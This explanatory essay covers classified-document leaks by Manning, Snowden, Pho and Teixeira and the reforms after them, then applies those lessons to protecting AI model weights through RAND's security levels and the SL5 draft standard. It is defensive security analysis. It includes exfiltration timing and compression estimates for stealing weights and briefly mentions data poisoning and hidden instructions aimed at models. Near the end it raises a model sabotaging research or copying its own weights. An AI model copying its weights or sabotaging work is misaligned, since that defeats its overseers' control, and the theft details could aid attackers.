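Much of this sharing took place on SIPRNet, the Pentagon's Secret network. Takai and Ferguson (2011), in *Joint Statement for the Record*, describe it as a classified internet where organisations post web pages that a search engine can find. It connected about 2,000 Defense Department locations and had between 400,000 and 500,000 users in the department. Press estimates were higher, at 500,000 to 600,000 in the NZ Herald and about 2.5 million in the BBC's *Siprnet*. The official range is more believable, because the Pentagon planned to issue 500,000 login cards to its SIPRNet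 users. The BBC's figure may include people who had the necessary clearance but no account.

State Department cables, the formal messages between Washington and its embassies, reached SIPRNet through a database called Net-Centric Diplomacy. In 2005, the Defense Department and the director of national intelligence agreed to pay for the database, which opened in 2006. Nearly half a million people could soon read the cables, but few diplomats had heard of the database, according to *WikiLeaks cable dump reveals flaws of State Department's information-sharing tool* (Warrick, 2010), a Washington Post article excerpted by beSpacific.

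No one was clearly responsible for deciding which of those people needed which cables. At a hearing in March 2011, Patrick Kennedy, the State Department's head of management, told senators that his department could not choose readers inside 65 other agencies, so each agency had to control its own staff's access. Thomas Ferguson, a senior Pentagon intelligence official, said at the same hearing that every SIPRNet user could access anything on the network that had no password. Their testimony is in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks* (2012).

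Suppose 500 offices each keep 1,000 classified documents that only their own 20 employees can open. One dishonest employee can take 1,000 documents. If the offices share all their files with all 10,000 employees, that person can take 500,000 documents, and 500 times as many people can open each one, even though the barrier around the network is as strong as before.

### Chelsea Manning's discs

Manning was a private in Iraq who provided intelligence for military operations. In early 2010, she began sending files to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. That May she told Adrian Lamo, a former hacker she had met online, that she had copied 250,000 cables onto CDs, and he reported her. The original charges mentioned more than 150,000 cables, but The Washington Times (2010) noted that her figure matched the number WikiLeaks said it had. WikiLeaks also published thousands of military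 documents from Afghanistan and 400,000 from Iraq.

The Pentagon had banned USB drives after the Agent.btz worm, but Manning's computer could still write to discs. Ferguson told the senators that the military had accepted this risk so that troops could quickly move data between networks and share it with allies. In the United States, many agencies had blocked ports for removable media for a decade or more. The military had begun installing monitoring software in 2008, and about 40 percent of its US-based systems had it by the time of the leak. Manning's base didn't, because the patchwork of systems in Iraq made new software hard to install. Ferguson acknowledged that the Pentagon had concentrated on outside intruders.

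Senator Susan Collins pointed out that her credit card company could spot an unusual charge almost immediately, while the military had missed more than a quarter of a million downloads in less than two months. She also asked why an analyst in Iraq could read cables about countries unrelated to her work. The analyst had access because the agencies had built the database for everyone and never divided it up.

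SIPRNet carries information only up to Secret, which limited how sensitive the cables could be. About 6 percent of them were Secret, according to the BBC, and the rest were Confidential or unclassified. The leak still did harm. Kennedy said that some foreign governments had become less willing to share information, and Takai and Ferguson wrote that the leak had endangered people who had cooperated with the United States. Once the files were published, every foreign intelligence service could read them without getting past SIPRNet's encryption.

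### Edward Snowden and the 1.5 million documents

Snowden worked at an NSA site in Hawaii, first as a systems administrator for the contractor Dell and from March 2013 as an analyst for another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) is the most detailed official account, although much of it is still redacted. It dates his first mass download to July 12, 2012.

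His methods did not require advanced skills. He used two bulk-downloading programs that the NSA kept on its networks for administrators' routine work. He then used his administrator's privileges to search colleagues' personal drives, and persuaded several colleagues to give him their login credentials so that he could open files he had no access to. One of those colleagues later lost their clearance and resigned.

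A fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's drive held far more than most people's and asked him about it, and Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his job. The NSA's alerts for abnormal traffic did not go off because he was supposed to move large numbers of files between servers. Software that looks for unusual behaviour has to compare it with what is usual for that person, so it can miss theft by an administrator whose normal work looks similar.

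After Snowden changed jobs, his new desk didn't have the type of workstation he had been using to copy files. He returned to his old desk after hours, a 20-minute drive away, although his work gave him no reason to go there. On May 15, 2013 he asked for medical leave, and four days later he flew to Hong Kong. Booz Allen began looking for him on June 3. It reported him to the NSA on June 5, the day *The Guardian* published the first of his documents.

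How much Snowden took is disputed. The committee says he removed 1.5 million documents from the NSA's internal network and JWICS, the Top Secret network. By August 2016 the press had published or referred to less than 0.1 percent of them, or fewer than 1,500. The 1.5 million figure is an estimate of what he copied, and it doesn't show how many files he took abroad or gave to anyone. He says he has not shared the full collection. The Pentagon reviewed all 1.5 million documents as a precaution, but the intelligence agencies assessed the damage from only a small part of them.

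The public evidence that Russia received the files from Snowden is weak. The committee quotes a Russian politician who said in 2016 that Snowden "did share intelligence" with the Russian government. The politician sat on a parliamentary defence committee, but he might have been guessing, or might have wanted Americans to believe it. The redacted passages may contain stronger evidence. The review is also hostile to Snowden, and the committee's staff interviewed neither him nor his colleagues directly. Its description of how he copied the files is more reliable than its judgements of his character, because the description draws on the NSA's forensic work.

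### Nghia Pho's home computer

Pho worked for Tailored Access Operations, the NSA unit that breaks into foreign computers. A search of his house found classified material, on paper and in digital form, that he had taken home between 2010 and 2015, The Washington Times (2018) reported. He told the court he had wanted to work from home to earn a promotion before he retired, according to the Associated Press' *Md. ex-NSA worker sentenced for taking secret documents home* (2018). The judge sentenced him to 66 months in prison.

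According to press reports, Russian hackers then took NSA hacking tools from his personal computer. Dark Reading's *Ex-NSA Developer Gets 5 1/2-Year Prison Sentence* (2018) dates the break-in to October 4, 2014, after he installed what seemed to be a pirated copy of Microsoft Office. The computer also ran antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. Because the NSA's tools were malicious programs, flagging them and sending copies to its maker would have been normal behavior for an antivirus program.

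American officials told reporters in 2017 that Russian intelligence had used Kaspersky's software to find the files. Kaspersky acknowledged that its software had collected NSA tools from a customer's computer, but said that its chief executive had ordered staff to delete them and that nobody had passed them on. It also said that the pirated program contained a backdoor that anyone might have used to get in. Kaspersky had an obvious interest in this explanation, but it is technically plausible, and the US government hasn't published the evidence for its own.

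Pho was probably the worker in these reports, but this hasn't been proven in public. Dark Reading states it as fact, and SecurityWeek's *Ex-NSA Hacker Sentenced to Jail Over Kaspersky Leak* says his leak led to the US government's ban on Kaspersky software. SiliconANGLE's *Former NSA employee gets 5+ years in jail* (2018) says only that Russian agents "allegedly" obtained the files. Pho pleaded guilty to keeping national defence information, so the court didn't have to decide who else had got hold of it. UPI (2018) reported that John Demers, the Justice Department's head of national security, said Pho's actions had made some intelligence capabilities unusable. That fits a theft by Russia, but the NSA might also abandon a tool because it couldn't be sure the tool was still secret.

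If the reports are right, Russia obtained the tools without entering an NSA network, because Pho had moved them from one of the best-protected networks in the world to a home computer with pirated software on it. A foreign service can steal files from such a person without recruiting him and without his knowledge. Pho had spent nearly ten years helping the NSA hack other people's computers, so he probably understood the danger.

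### The reforms after WikiLeaks

The Pentagon first tried to stop people copying files onto discs. By March 2011 it had disabled disc copying on about 88 percent of SIPRNet computers. The other 12 percent were mostly in war zones, where Manning had worked. The Pentagon put these under a two-person rule, which bars an employee from copying files to removable media alone, so a thief needs an accomplice or an inattentive colleague. Login cards were meant to identify each user reliably, and eventually to let a database check a user's role before showing them a file.

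In October 2011 President Obama signed The White House's *Executive Order 13587* (2011), which extended the effort to the whole government. According to a summary from The White House, every agency that uses classified networks must appoint a senior official to oversee sharing and security, run a programme to detect and prevent insider threats, and assess its own compliance. *Near-term Measures to Reduce the Risk of High-Impact Unauthorized Disclosures*, a government document, lists the steering committee's first priorities:

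- reducing the risks of removable media
- reducing anonymity on the networks
- setting up insider-threat programmes
- improving control over who can access what
- improving audits of what users do

Officials expected monitoring to deter people as well as catch them. Ferguson and Teresa Takai, the Pentagon's chief information officer, told Congress that people simply knowing they were monitored "creates deterrence of willful mischief", according to the Federation of American Scientists (2012).

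Snowden began his mass downloads nine months after Obama signed the order. The House Intelligence Committee concluded that fairly simple measures would have stopped him or greatly reduced what he took. It named automatic detection of bulk-downloading tools, disabled media ports for staff who didn't need them, and a two-person rule for transfers. The NSA listed such improvements afterwards, but had not completed many of them by July 2014 and still had four unfinished in August 2016. That month the Pentagon's inspector general found that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of users with special privileges.

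The committee's judgement about the measures is probably right for someone who copies hundreds of thousands of files. It does not establish how well the measures would work against someone who takes a few pages at a time.

### Jack Teixeira and the ignored warnings

Teixeira maintained computers for the 102nd Intelligence Wing at an Air National Guard base on Cape Cod. In 2022 he began typing out classified information and posting it to a group on Discord, a chat platform popular with video gamers. He later took printed documents home and posted photographs of them. The Washington Times (2023) reported that there were more than 40 images and that most of the information was about the war in Ukraine. The pictures reached a wide audience in April 2023, and the FBI arrested him that month. In November 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

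By then the government had had more than a decade to carry out the reforms. Controls on discs and USB drives made no difference, because he took the information out on paper and in his memory. The Air Force inspector general found that night-shift staff could print large numbers of documents without supervision or any check on what they printed.

His colleagues noticed more than the software detected. Memos from his unit, which prosecutors later filed in court, describe a supervisor seeing him write a note about classified intelligence in September 2022 and put it in his pocket. Supervisors told him to stop taking notes and looking into intelligence that wasn't part of his job. They warned him again in October, after he asked very specific questions at a briefing. He kept his access even after a supervisor saw him reading unrelated intelligence again in January 2023.

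The inspector general found that some people in the unit knew enough to report him to security officials but chose not to give them the full details, partly because they feared the officials would overreact. A full report at that stage could have shortened the leak by months. The inspector general found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was posting the information online. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, ranging from a staff sergeant to a colonel, and removed the wing's commander.

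Ferguson had described this problem at the 2011 hearing. Manning had also shown signs of trouble before the leak, and Ferguson said that supervisors needed training to recognise such behaviour and had to be willing to act on it. He said some held back because they thought a report might reflect badly on them. Persuading supervisors to report people they work with closely is much harder for agencies than buying monitoring software.

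The unit had also neglected the "need to know" rule. Nextgov's *USAF cracks down on ‘need to know’ violations in wake of Discord* (2023) reported that many staff had treated access to the system as permission to read what was on it. Teixeira needed access to repair computers, but that work didn't require him to read about Ukraine.

### Prosecutions since Teixeira

Later cases suggest that the government has become quicker at finding some leakers, but small thefts are still hard to prevent. Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst, printed two Top Secret documents about an American ally's military plans on October 17, 2024. He took them home, photographed them and sent out the pictures, which appeared on social media the next day. The FBI arrested him on November 12, and in June 2025 a judge sentenced him to 37 months in prison. Records of who had opened and printed the documents would have narrowed the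 search, but only after the documents had leaked.

Korbein Schultz, an Army intelligence analyst, worked for a paying contact from June 2022 until his arrest in March 2024. The contact found him through a freelance work website and claimed to represent a consulting firm. Schultz came to believe the contact was connected to the Chinese government. Prosecutors said Schultz supplied at least 92 sensitive military documents for about $42,000. In April 2025 a judge sentenced him to seven years in prison.

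Ninety-two documents in 21 months is about one a week. An alarm set to catch someone like Manning would have to ignore a rate that low, because almost every analyst opens more than one document a week for legitimate reasons. A recruiter can also ask for particular documents, so the insider doesn't have to copy everything. Manning and Snowden gave their files to people who published them, which would have revealed the thefts in any case. A foreign intelligence service has strong reason to keep a theft secret, because it wants its source to stay in place.

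Insider-threat checks did better against John Murray Rowe, an engineer who had worked for defence contractors for decades. His employer dismissed him after he broke security rules and asked whether he could get a Russian security clearance. The FBI then sent an undercover employee posing as a Russian agent. Rowe had lost his access by then, but he still remembered secrets about fighter jets' electronic defences and gave them to the employee. A judge sentenced him to 126 months for attempted espionage, according to the Justice Department's *Former Defense Contractor Sentenced to Over 10 Years in Prison*.

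These prosecutions can't show how well the reforms work overall. Prosecutors charge only the people investigators catch, and nobody knows how many others decided against stealing because they expected to be caught.

### The case against closing the files again

Senators Collins and Joseph Lieberman, who had written the main law on intelligence sharing, feared that the response to Manning would undo it. Lieberman said critics of sharing were "putting an axe to a problem that requires a scalpel". The senators had recent examples of agencies failing to share. In 2009 a warning about Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab reached an American embassy but did not reach the National Counterterrorism Center in time to keep him off a plane he tried to blow up. The same year an Army psychiatrist, Nidal Hasan, killed 13 people at Fort Hood. An FBI-led task force had known he was writing to a terrorist suspect but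 had not told the Army.

An opinion article in The Washington Times (2010) made a similar objection when the State Department cut its cable database off from SIPRNet. It argued that agencies had also separated their information in the 1990s, and that this had contributed to the intelligence failures before the September 11 attacks. The Markle Foundation's national security task force wanted agencies to keep sharing information, but with logs that nobody could alter and finer control over access.

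The danger is real, but the two failures in 2009 support broad database access less than they seem to. Both happened while hundreds of thousands of people could search SIPRNet. The information was available to some officials, but the ones who needed it either didn't receive it or didn't recognise its importance. Giving a private in Iraq access to cables from every embassy would not have solved that problem.

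The State Department also sent 2.4 million cables to other agencies through its older distribution systems over the period in which it put about 250,000 into the database, Kennedy told the senators. It kept these systems running after the leak and left the database on JWICS. People who had SIPRNet but not JWICS, including many soldiers, lost access to the database. Kennedy (2011), in *Statement of Ambassador Patrick Kennedy*, described a possible compromise in which users could search the cables' subject lines and then request the full text through their own agency. An analyst could still discover that a cable existed, although a request takes time and a dull subject line can hide an important fact.

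Limits on bulk copying hinder information sharing very little. An analyst who read one cable every two minutes, eight hours a day, would need more than four working years to finish 250,000. Some staff need large collections for computer analysis, but they can apply for an exception, and they are few enough to monitor closely.

The 9/11 Commission's warning applies most strongly to limits on what people may read. Takai and Ferguson conceded that a general intelligence analyst would still need "enormous amounts of data", however carefully the Pentagon defined roles. If an agency restricts analysts to the subjects it expects to matter, they may miss unexpected connections. Schultz and Rahman were both analysts, and rules strict enough to stop them would also have hindered honest colleagues.

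That argument doesn't apply to the people who maintain the computers. Snowden was a systems administrator for most of the time he was taking files, and Teixeira was an IT worker. Neither job required reading intelligence reports, so agencies could have kept the reports from them without hiding anything from analysts. Agencies could do much of this by encrypting files so that administrators can move them but not open them, although somebody would still have to manage the keys.

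## The proposal to put AI development behind an air gap

Security researchers have proposed that AI companies keep their most capable models on networks with no connection to the internet, roughly as governments do with Top Secret files. They mainly want to protect a model's weights, the numbers set during training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. A company's weights normally fall outside the government's classification system, so the company decides how far to separate them from other networks.

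### How weights differ from documents

The American research organisation RAND focused on weights in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* because a thief who has them avoids the expense of training. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs the model's architecture, which he might be able to infer from the weights, and computers to run it on. RAND estimated that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

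An AI model's weights are worth far more whole than in pieces, so catching a slow theft halfway through can prevent most of the harm. Half of a model may not work at all, while a foreign service that stole half of the OPM background-check files would still have records on more than ten million people. The size of the weights also helps, because nobody can memorise a trillion numbers, whereas officials can retype a Secret fact from memory, as people probably did in Hillary Clinton's emails.

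On the other hand, the weights of a model in use can't be locked in a safe like a document, because every group of machines that runs the model needs a copy. A popular model may have copies in several data centres, and a thief needs to steal only one.

People who use a model rarely need to see its weights, because they send questions and get answers. A company can therefore let millions of people use a model without letting them copy it. This is impossible with a document, which people have to read to use. Most designs for protecting weights depend on this difference.

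### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. They listed 38 ways to steal model weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could use each one. They defined five security levels (SLs), each based on the kinds of attacker a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
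| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication and access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, never on staff devices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, and four independent layers of security |
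| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network and eight independent layers |

The researchers did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard methods could yet protect an internet-connected system from a skilled and persistent state attacker. They thought that no company could achieve SL5 at the time, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. Even their SL5 design allowed the weights of models in production use to be outside the isolated network.

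The scale is based on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed most about its upper end. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. The SL5 list is therefore better read as a set of sensible precautions than as a proven design.

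### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to turn the top level into something a company could build. In *Security*, a talk that May, Thiergart (2025) described it as a group of around 40 people from across the industry. Its technical group had 100 members by March 2026, when Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The standard's acknowledgements include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though being named there doesn't imply that they endorse the text.

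The task force wants companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to disconnect if they choose to, but isn't asking them to do so now. It also wants them to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The first draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff.

It assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. They have years to work, up to $1 billion, and access that their state has built up over decades. That budget may be too low. The 2024 scale's lead author, Sella Nevo, said in RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026) that the most capable states can spend billions and combine digital, physical and insider attacks.

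The draft is mainly for a company that is close to fully automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to get more value from the research its models do internally than from selling access to them. If they are wrong, isolation will cost the company much more, because customers can't reach a model behind an air gap.

The design has two zones, one inside the other:

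| Zone | What is there | What code may run | Network connections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight enclave | The protected weights, and machines that train, run or study the model | Only code that has passed testing and carries a valid digital signature | A limited connection to the rest of the SL5 network |
| Rest of the SL5 network | Researchers, their experiments and lower-risk models | Experimental code too, in confined environments | Encrypted links between sites, but none to outside networks |

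The SL5 network can cover several sites, such as an office in San Francisco and a data centre in another state. Data travelling between sites passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one device shouldn't expose the data. The network resembles JWICS, the government's Top Secret network, more than a computer in a locked room, because its separation depends partly on encryption.

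Each weight enclave has to be in a single facility. A live connection lets researchers elsewhere on the SL5 network send prompts to an enclave and get answers back, so although the draft calls the enclaves "air-gapped subnetworks", each is strictly a segmented zone within an air-gapped network. The Operation Highland hackers reached their target through a server that was allowed to connect to it, and anyone who got into the wider SL5 network would look for a similar route into the enclave.

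#### Signed code

A researcher who wants to run a new program in an enclave writes it elsewhere and submits it for testing. If it passes, the company signs it digitally, and the AI chips run only signed programs. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside the enclave. If the login servers at the Highland victim had enforced such a rule, Velvet Ant's altered programs should have failed the check, unless the group had also stolen the signing key or inserted its changes before the programs were signed.

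Signatures can't rule out what the draft calls composition attacks, in which a hacker runs several approved operations in an order that leaks data. The chips could accept only approved sequences, or the company could combine operations into larger units and check each unit as a whole. The task force lists whether either approach is feasible as an open question.

#### Screening what comes in

All data from outside first goes to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Software screens it, and people review at least some of what the software flags. Agent.btz got onto classified American networks because somebody was transferring data to them from an unclassified one. An AI company has to worry about text as well as programs, because an attacker could plant documents that teach a model to behave badly in certain situations, or hide instructions in a web page that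 a model might read.

Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening is not enough against sophisticated attackers. This is a serious weakness, because the design stops stolen data from leaving much more reliably than it stops hostile data from entering.

#### Buildings and people

The rooms follow American government standards for handling sensitive compartmented information, with shielding against stray radio signals, no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes require them. Only staff in the highest of five vetting tiers may enter without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Two people must also approve important operations on the weights, a rule that would have made Edward Snowden's copying much harder.

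Employees fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's clearance questionnaire. A company that collects these forms will hold a small version of the database that hackers took from OPM, and will have to protect that as well.

### How long it would take to copy a model out

The draft's last line of defence against network theft is a limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. Hardware enforces the limit, so it should hold even if hackers secretly control the enclave's other computers.

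Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes. The weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief needs about 4.4 hours to copy them. At one megabit per second, it takes 185 days.

The thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that companies compress models only to the point where they still run efficiently, while a thief can compress them much further and repair the damage later with extra training. They estimated that this could make the stolen file 16 to 100 times smaller.

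| Size of the stolen file | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 1 kilobit per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 terabytes (uncompressed) | 4.4 hours | 185 days | 507 years |
| 125 gigabytes (16 times smaller) | 17 minutes | 12 days | 32 years |
| 20 gigabytes (100 times smaller) | 3 minutes | 44 hours | 5 years |

The evidence is better for the lower compression ratio. Brown and colleagues reported compressing a 1.5-billion-parameter model 16-fold with a loss of only 1.6 percentage points on a standard knowledge test. A 7-billion-parameter model's score on the same test fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent under milder compression, though that model received much less repair training. For larger models, they measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals but did not run full performance tests. A company setting a limit should still plan for compression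 of at least 16 times, because the thief can keep improving the method after the theft.

Compression also reduces the chance of catching the thief. In Brown and colleagues' model, the chance of detection is the same each day. If it is 1 percent, a thief who needs 185 days has about a 16 percent chance of finishing unnoticed. Compressing the file to a sixteenth of its size cuts the time to 12 days and raises that chance to 89 percent.

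The draft gives no figure for the limit. Each company would set its own, based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects, and the task force lists the specific thresholds among its open questions. RAND's experts had already disagreed about such limits in 2024, with some calling them extremely useful and hardly a burden on legitimate work, and others thinking they would be ineffective and seriously harm legitimate work.

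Their disagreement may partly reflect different kinds of work. A word of plain English takes about 48 bits, so a megabit per second carries more than 20,000 words a second, which is more than a research team can read. A public service needs far more. Brown and colleagues assumed about 100 million daily users, each receiving ten pages of text, for a total of 24 trillion bits a day. That is larger than the whole trillion-parameter model. A limit high enough for those users would let a thief who took over the outgoing connection copy even the uncompressed weights in 16 hours. Thiergart and colleagues say that their limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and that a company needs other controls if it isn't.

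Companies can also shrink the output. The draft suggests removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or sending out only a plan for an experiment and having a weaker model outside carry it out. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, had a model rewrite its answers concisely and then compressed the text to about 3 percent of its original size. At that ratio the public service would send out 0.7 trillion bits a day, and copying the uncompressed weights would take 22 days. A thief who compressed the weights 16-fold would need less than a day and a half.

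Rinberg and colleagues also tried a more extreme method, in which a small model asks a stronger one ten yes-or-no questions and each answer conveys one bit. On one set of school mathematics problems, the small model corrected its answers to 23 percent of the problems that it had got wrong and the stronger model had got right. It corrected 19 percent when it answered its own questions instead, so most of the gain came from the extra thinking, and ten bits are still a poor substitute for a full answer.

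A bandwidth limit doesn't stop someone from carrying data out on a drive, so the design also needs guards and two-person rules. Transfers too large for the limit have to go on encrypted physical media. Encryption protects the contents if someone steals a drive, but the drive can still carry malware, as USB drives did in earlier cases. The limit barely protects research ideas because, as RAND has noted, they can leak through a conversation.

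### Secure weight modules and confidential computing

Banks and certificate authorities often keep cryptographic keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs data with a key but never releases the key. In 2024 RAND recommended developing a similar device for AI. Prompts would go in and answers would come out, but the device would have no command for reading the model's weights. This could protect models that serve customers online, which can't be air-gapped.

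A key is tiny, but a large model needs many chips working together, so the module might have to enclose whole racks of equipment and still let technicians replace broken parts. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked a tamper-proof module for model weights eighth in importance among AI security priorities and confidential computing fourth.

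Confidential computing uses chip features to protect data while the chip processes it, so that even someone who controls the rest of the server can't read it. The security company Irregular has published a white paper with Anthropic on designing such systems for running AI models. Current chips don't meet the SL5 draft's requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, memory isolation depends on a separate processor, and manufacturers generally don't promise protection against someone who physically attacks the hardware. Companies have to ask for better features years ahead because manufacturers can't add them to a finished chip.

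RAND became more optimistic about isolated systems that only run finished models. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes SL5 facilities that use one-way data diodes and mathematical proofs that critical components behave correctly. It concludes that they can be built today with proven technologies. But RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because their fixed software, limited connections and restricted access would not suit most customers. The report also urges others to begin detailed design and prototyping, so its conclusion is about what engineers could build, and nobody has yet tested it against a state attacker.

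### Whether an AI company could work in isolation

The strongest objection to putting a whole AI company behind an air gap is that it sells access to its models over the internet. If it puts the same model on public servers, a thief can try to steal that copy instead, so the air gap can protect a model only while the company keeps it for internal use. The company might do that for a few months before a release, or indefinitely for a model it considers too dangerous to sell, but it would need income from other models in the meantime. According to Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas*, running models and continuing research appear to account for a growing share of spending on computing. The effect of isolation on a company depends heavily on how it divides its machines between customers and research.

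Training across several sites would also be harder. The draft doesn't allow direct network connections between enclaves, so large transfers would have to go by courier. The main problem is delay, because machines training one model together normally exchange updates many times an hour. Volume matters less, since a courier who carries 2 terabytes once a day moves as much data as a connection running constantly at 185 megabits per second. The draft mentions, as a speculative alternative, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in which sites exchange updates once a day. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that distributed training may prove infeasible under their rules. A company could avoid the problem by building one very large data centre, if it could find enough electricity in one place.

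Researchers also rely on outside software and data. An engineer can normally install a newly released code library in a minute. Behind the gap, she would have to wait for screening, and also for testing and signing if the library had to run in an enclave. An AI agent that searches the web would have to search a stored copy instead. Companies could prepare for much of this by bringing in popular libraries and large collections of web pages in advance, although the copies would go out of date.

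Vetting would restrict hiring, particularly from abroad, and some talented people may refuse to work in a windowless room under constant monitoring. A company that accepted all these restrictions might fall behind a competitor that did not. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how much such measures would reduce productivity, and nobody has published a measurement from an AI company that tried them, so the effect on research could be ruinous or barely noticeable.

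The draft answers one version of the objection, that researchers can't work if they can't reach the model. Its design lets them reach it by putting researchers, computers and models inside the same gap. Researchers could send prompts to the strongest model from an office in another city and try out unreviewed code in confined environments outside the enclave. The design would most affect people who work directly with the weights, such as engineers who train the model or study its internal workings. As AI models do more of the research, more of the work could continue without outside contact, although the models, too, would need fresh data.

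AI models already run on classified government networks. Microsoft installed GPT-4 on an isolated Top Secret cloud for American intelligence agencies in 2024, and Anthropic announced in 2025 that agencies were using its Claude Gov models in classified environments. These cases show that a large model can be useful without an internet connection. They are much weaker evidence about developing one that way, because the agencies received finished models that the companies had trained elsewhere. Isolating the agencies' copies also doesn't protect the weights of any version a company keeps on its ordinary systems.

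On this evidence, isolation looks practical for running a finished model for a limited group of users, and plausible but untested for a company's most sensitive research. It doesn't suit a mass-market service. A company could therefore isolate a few models and leave the rest of its business online, much as governments do with their files, but it would have to decide which models to isolate before anyone stole them.

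### What AI companies do now

The leading companies are well short of SL5. In its 2025 report on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, Anthropic lists limits on outgoing bandwidth, two-person approval for some actions, and controls on the software that staff devices can run. Two of those ideas also appear in the SL5 draft, but Anthropic designed its ASL-3 security to defend against non-state attackers.

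*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an article on the security of companies' internal models, puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3, which is meant to stop criminals and insiders but not states. A report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* similarly found that neither existing data centres nor the AI companies could stop states from stealing model weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also describes how, in April 2026, unauthorised users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but the hackers who breached OPM's network also got in with a contractor's login.

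A company that waits to disconnect until its models become more valuable may act too late. It can't recover weights that somebody has already copied. If hackers are already inside its systems, software they have altered might also move behind the gap with the equipment, undetected. When OPM evicted one intruder from its network in 2014, another was already there and stayed for almost a year.

### What the draft leaves open

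Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that some problems remain unsolved. They doubt that private vetting is good enough, since a company can't search government intelligence files for an applicant's foreign contacts. Better vetting might require classified contracts, information from the government or a new law. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to develop the necessary hardware, software, facilities and personnel security. Government help would create other difficulties, because officials might want a say in whom a company hires and what it does with its models.

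The task force is also unsure whether any long-distance connection can be secure against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row. If none can, the wider SL5 network might have to shrink to a single site, and the office in San Francisco would lose its access. Suitable AI chips may not be available in time for 2028 or 2029, and the draft doesn't settle whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

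Another unsolved problem is that the model itself might sabotage research or copy its own weights elsewhere. The draft treats this as a kind of insider threat. Many of the same defences would help, including the bandwidth limit and signed code, but version 0.1 has no measures specifically for this. Two-person rules assume that the two people are independent, but two copies of one model might not be.

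The company's own chief security officer or site manager would certify that its secure rooms meet the standard. The draft raises the question of whether this means much without government accreditation. The record of American defence suppliers is discouraging, since MORSECORP greatly overstated its cybersecurity score even though its customer could sue.

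## AI research knowledge on ordinary company networks

An air gap around a model's weights does little to protect the knowledge of how to build the next model. That knowledge is in code, design documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and much of it is on the company's ordinary connected network. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work on weights to "algorithmic insights", meaning new techniques, methods and design know-how that make AI systems substantially better or cheaper. The term excludes the weights themselves, raw training data and general knowledge already public.

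### What a rival could learn without the weights

If a foreign intelligence service can read everything on an AI company's office network but can't reach the model weights, what it gains depends on the material there and on whether a developer in its own country has the chips and engineers to use that material.

| Material | What a well-equipped rival could do with it |
| --- | --- |
| A full training recipe (techniques, settings and data choices) and the code that runs it | Train a comparable model, if it can also get similar data |
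| A single new technique | Improve its own models, perhaps for several generations |
| Records of failed experiments | Avoid the same dead ends |
| Code and designs for data centres | Build its own computing systems sooner |
| Plans | Guess what a competitor will release and when |
| Chat and email | Fill gaps in the documents and learn who knows what |
| Staff lists | Choose whom to recruit, bribe or phish |

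Only the full recipe comes close to letting a rival reproduce a model. Even then the rival would get a similar model rather than a copy, because training from a different random starting point produces different weights. The other material would mainly save the rival time and money.

The savings could still be large. If a company tests 40 ideas at $1 million each and three work, a rival that reads the results can spend $3 million instead of $40 million. The rival saves money by skipping the failed ideas, which researchers seldom publish.

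Better methods also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. At that rate, a developer whose methods are a year out of date needs about 2.8 times as much computing for the same result. On a training run that costs $200 million, a year of better methods would save about $130 million. A thief would gain less, because the estimate covers progress across the whole field, including published methods.

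Chat and email reveal more in aggregate, as government records do. A reader would learn little from a message about one slow training run, but a year of such messages might show which settings the company tried and which it kept.

### Why methods are harder to contain than weights

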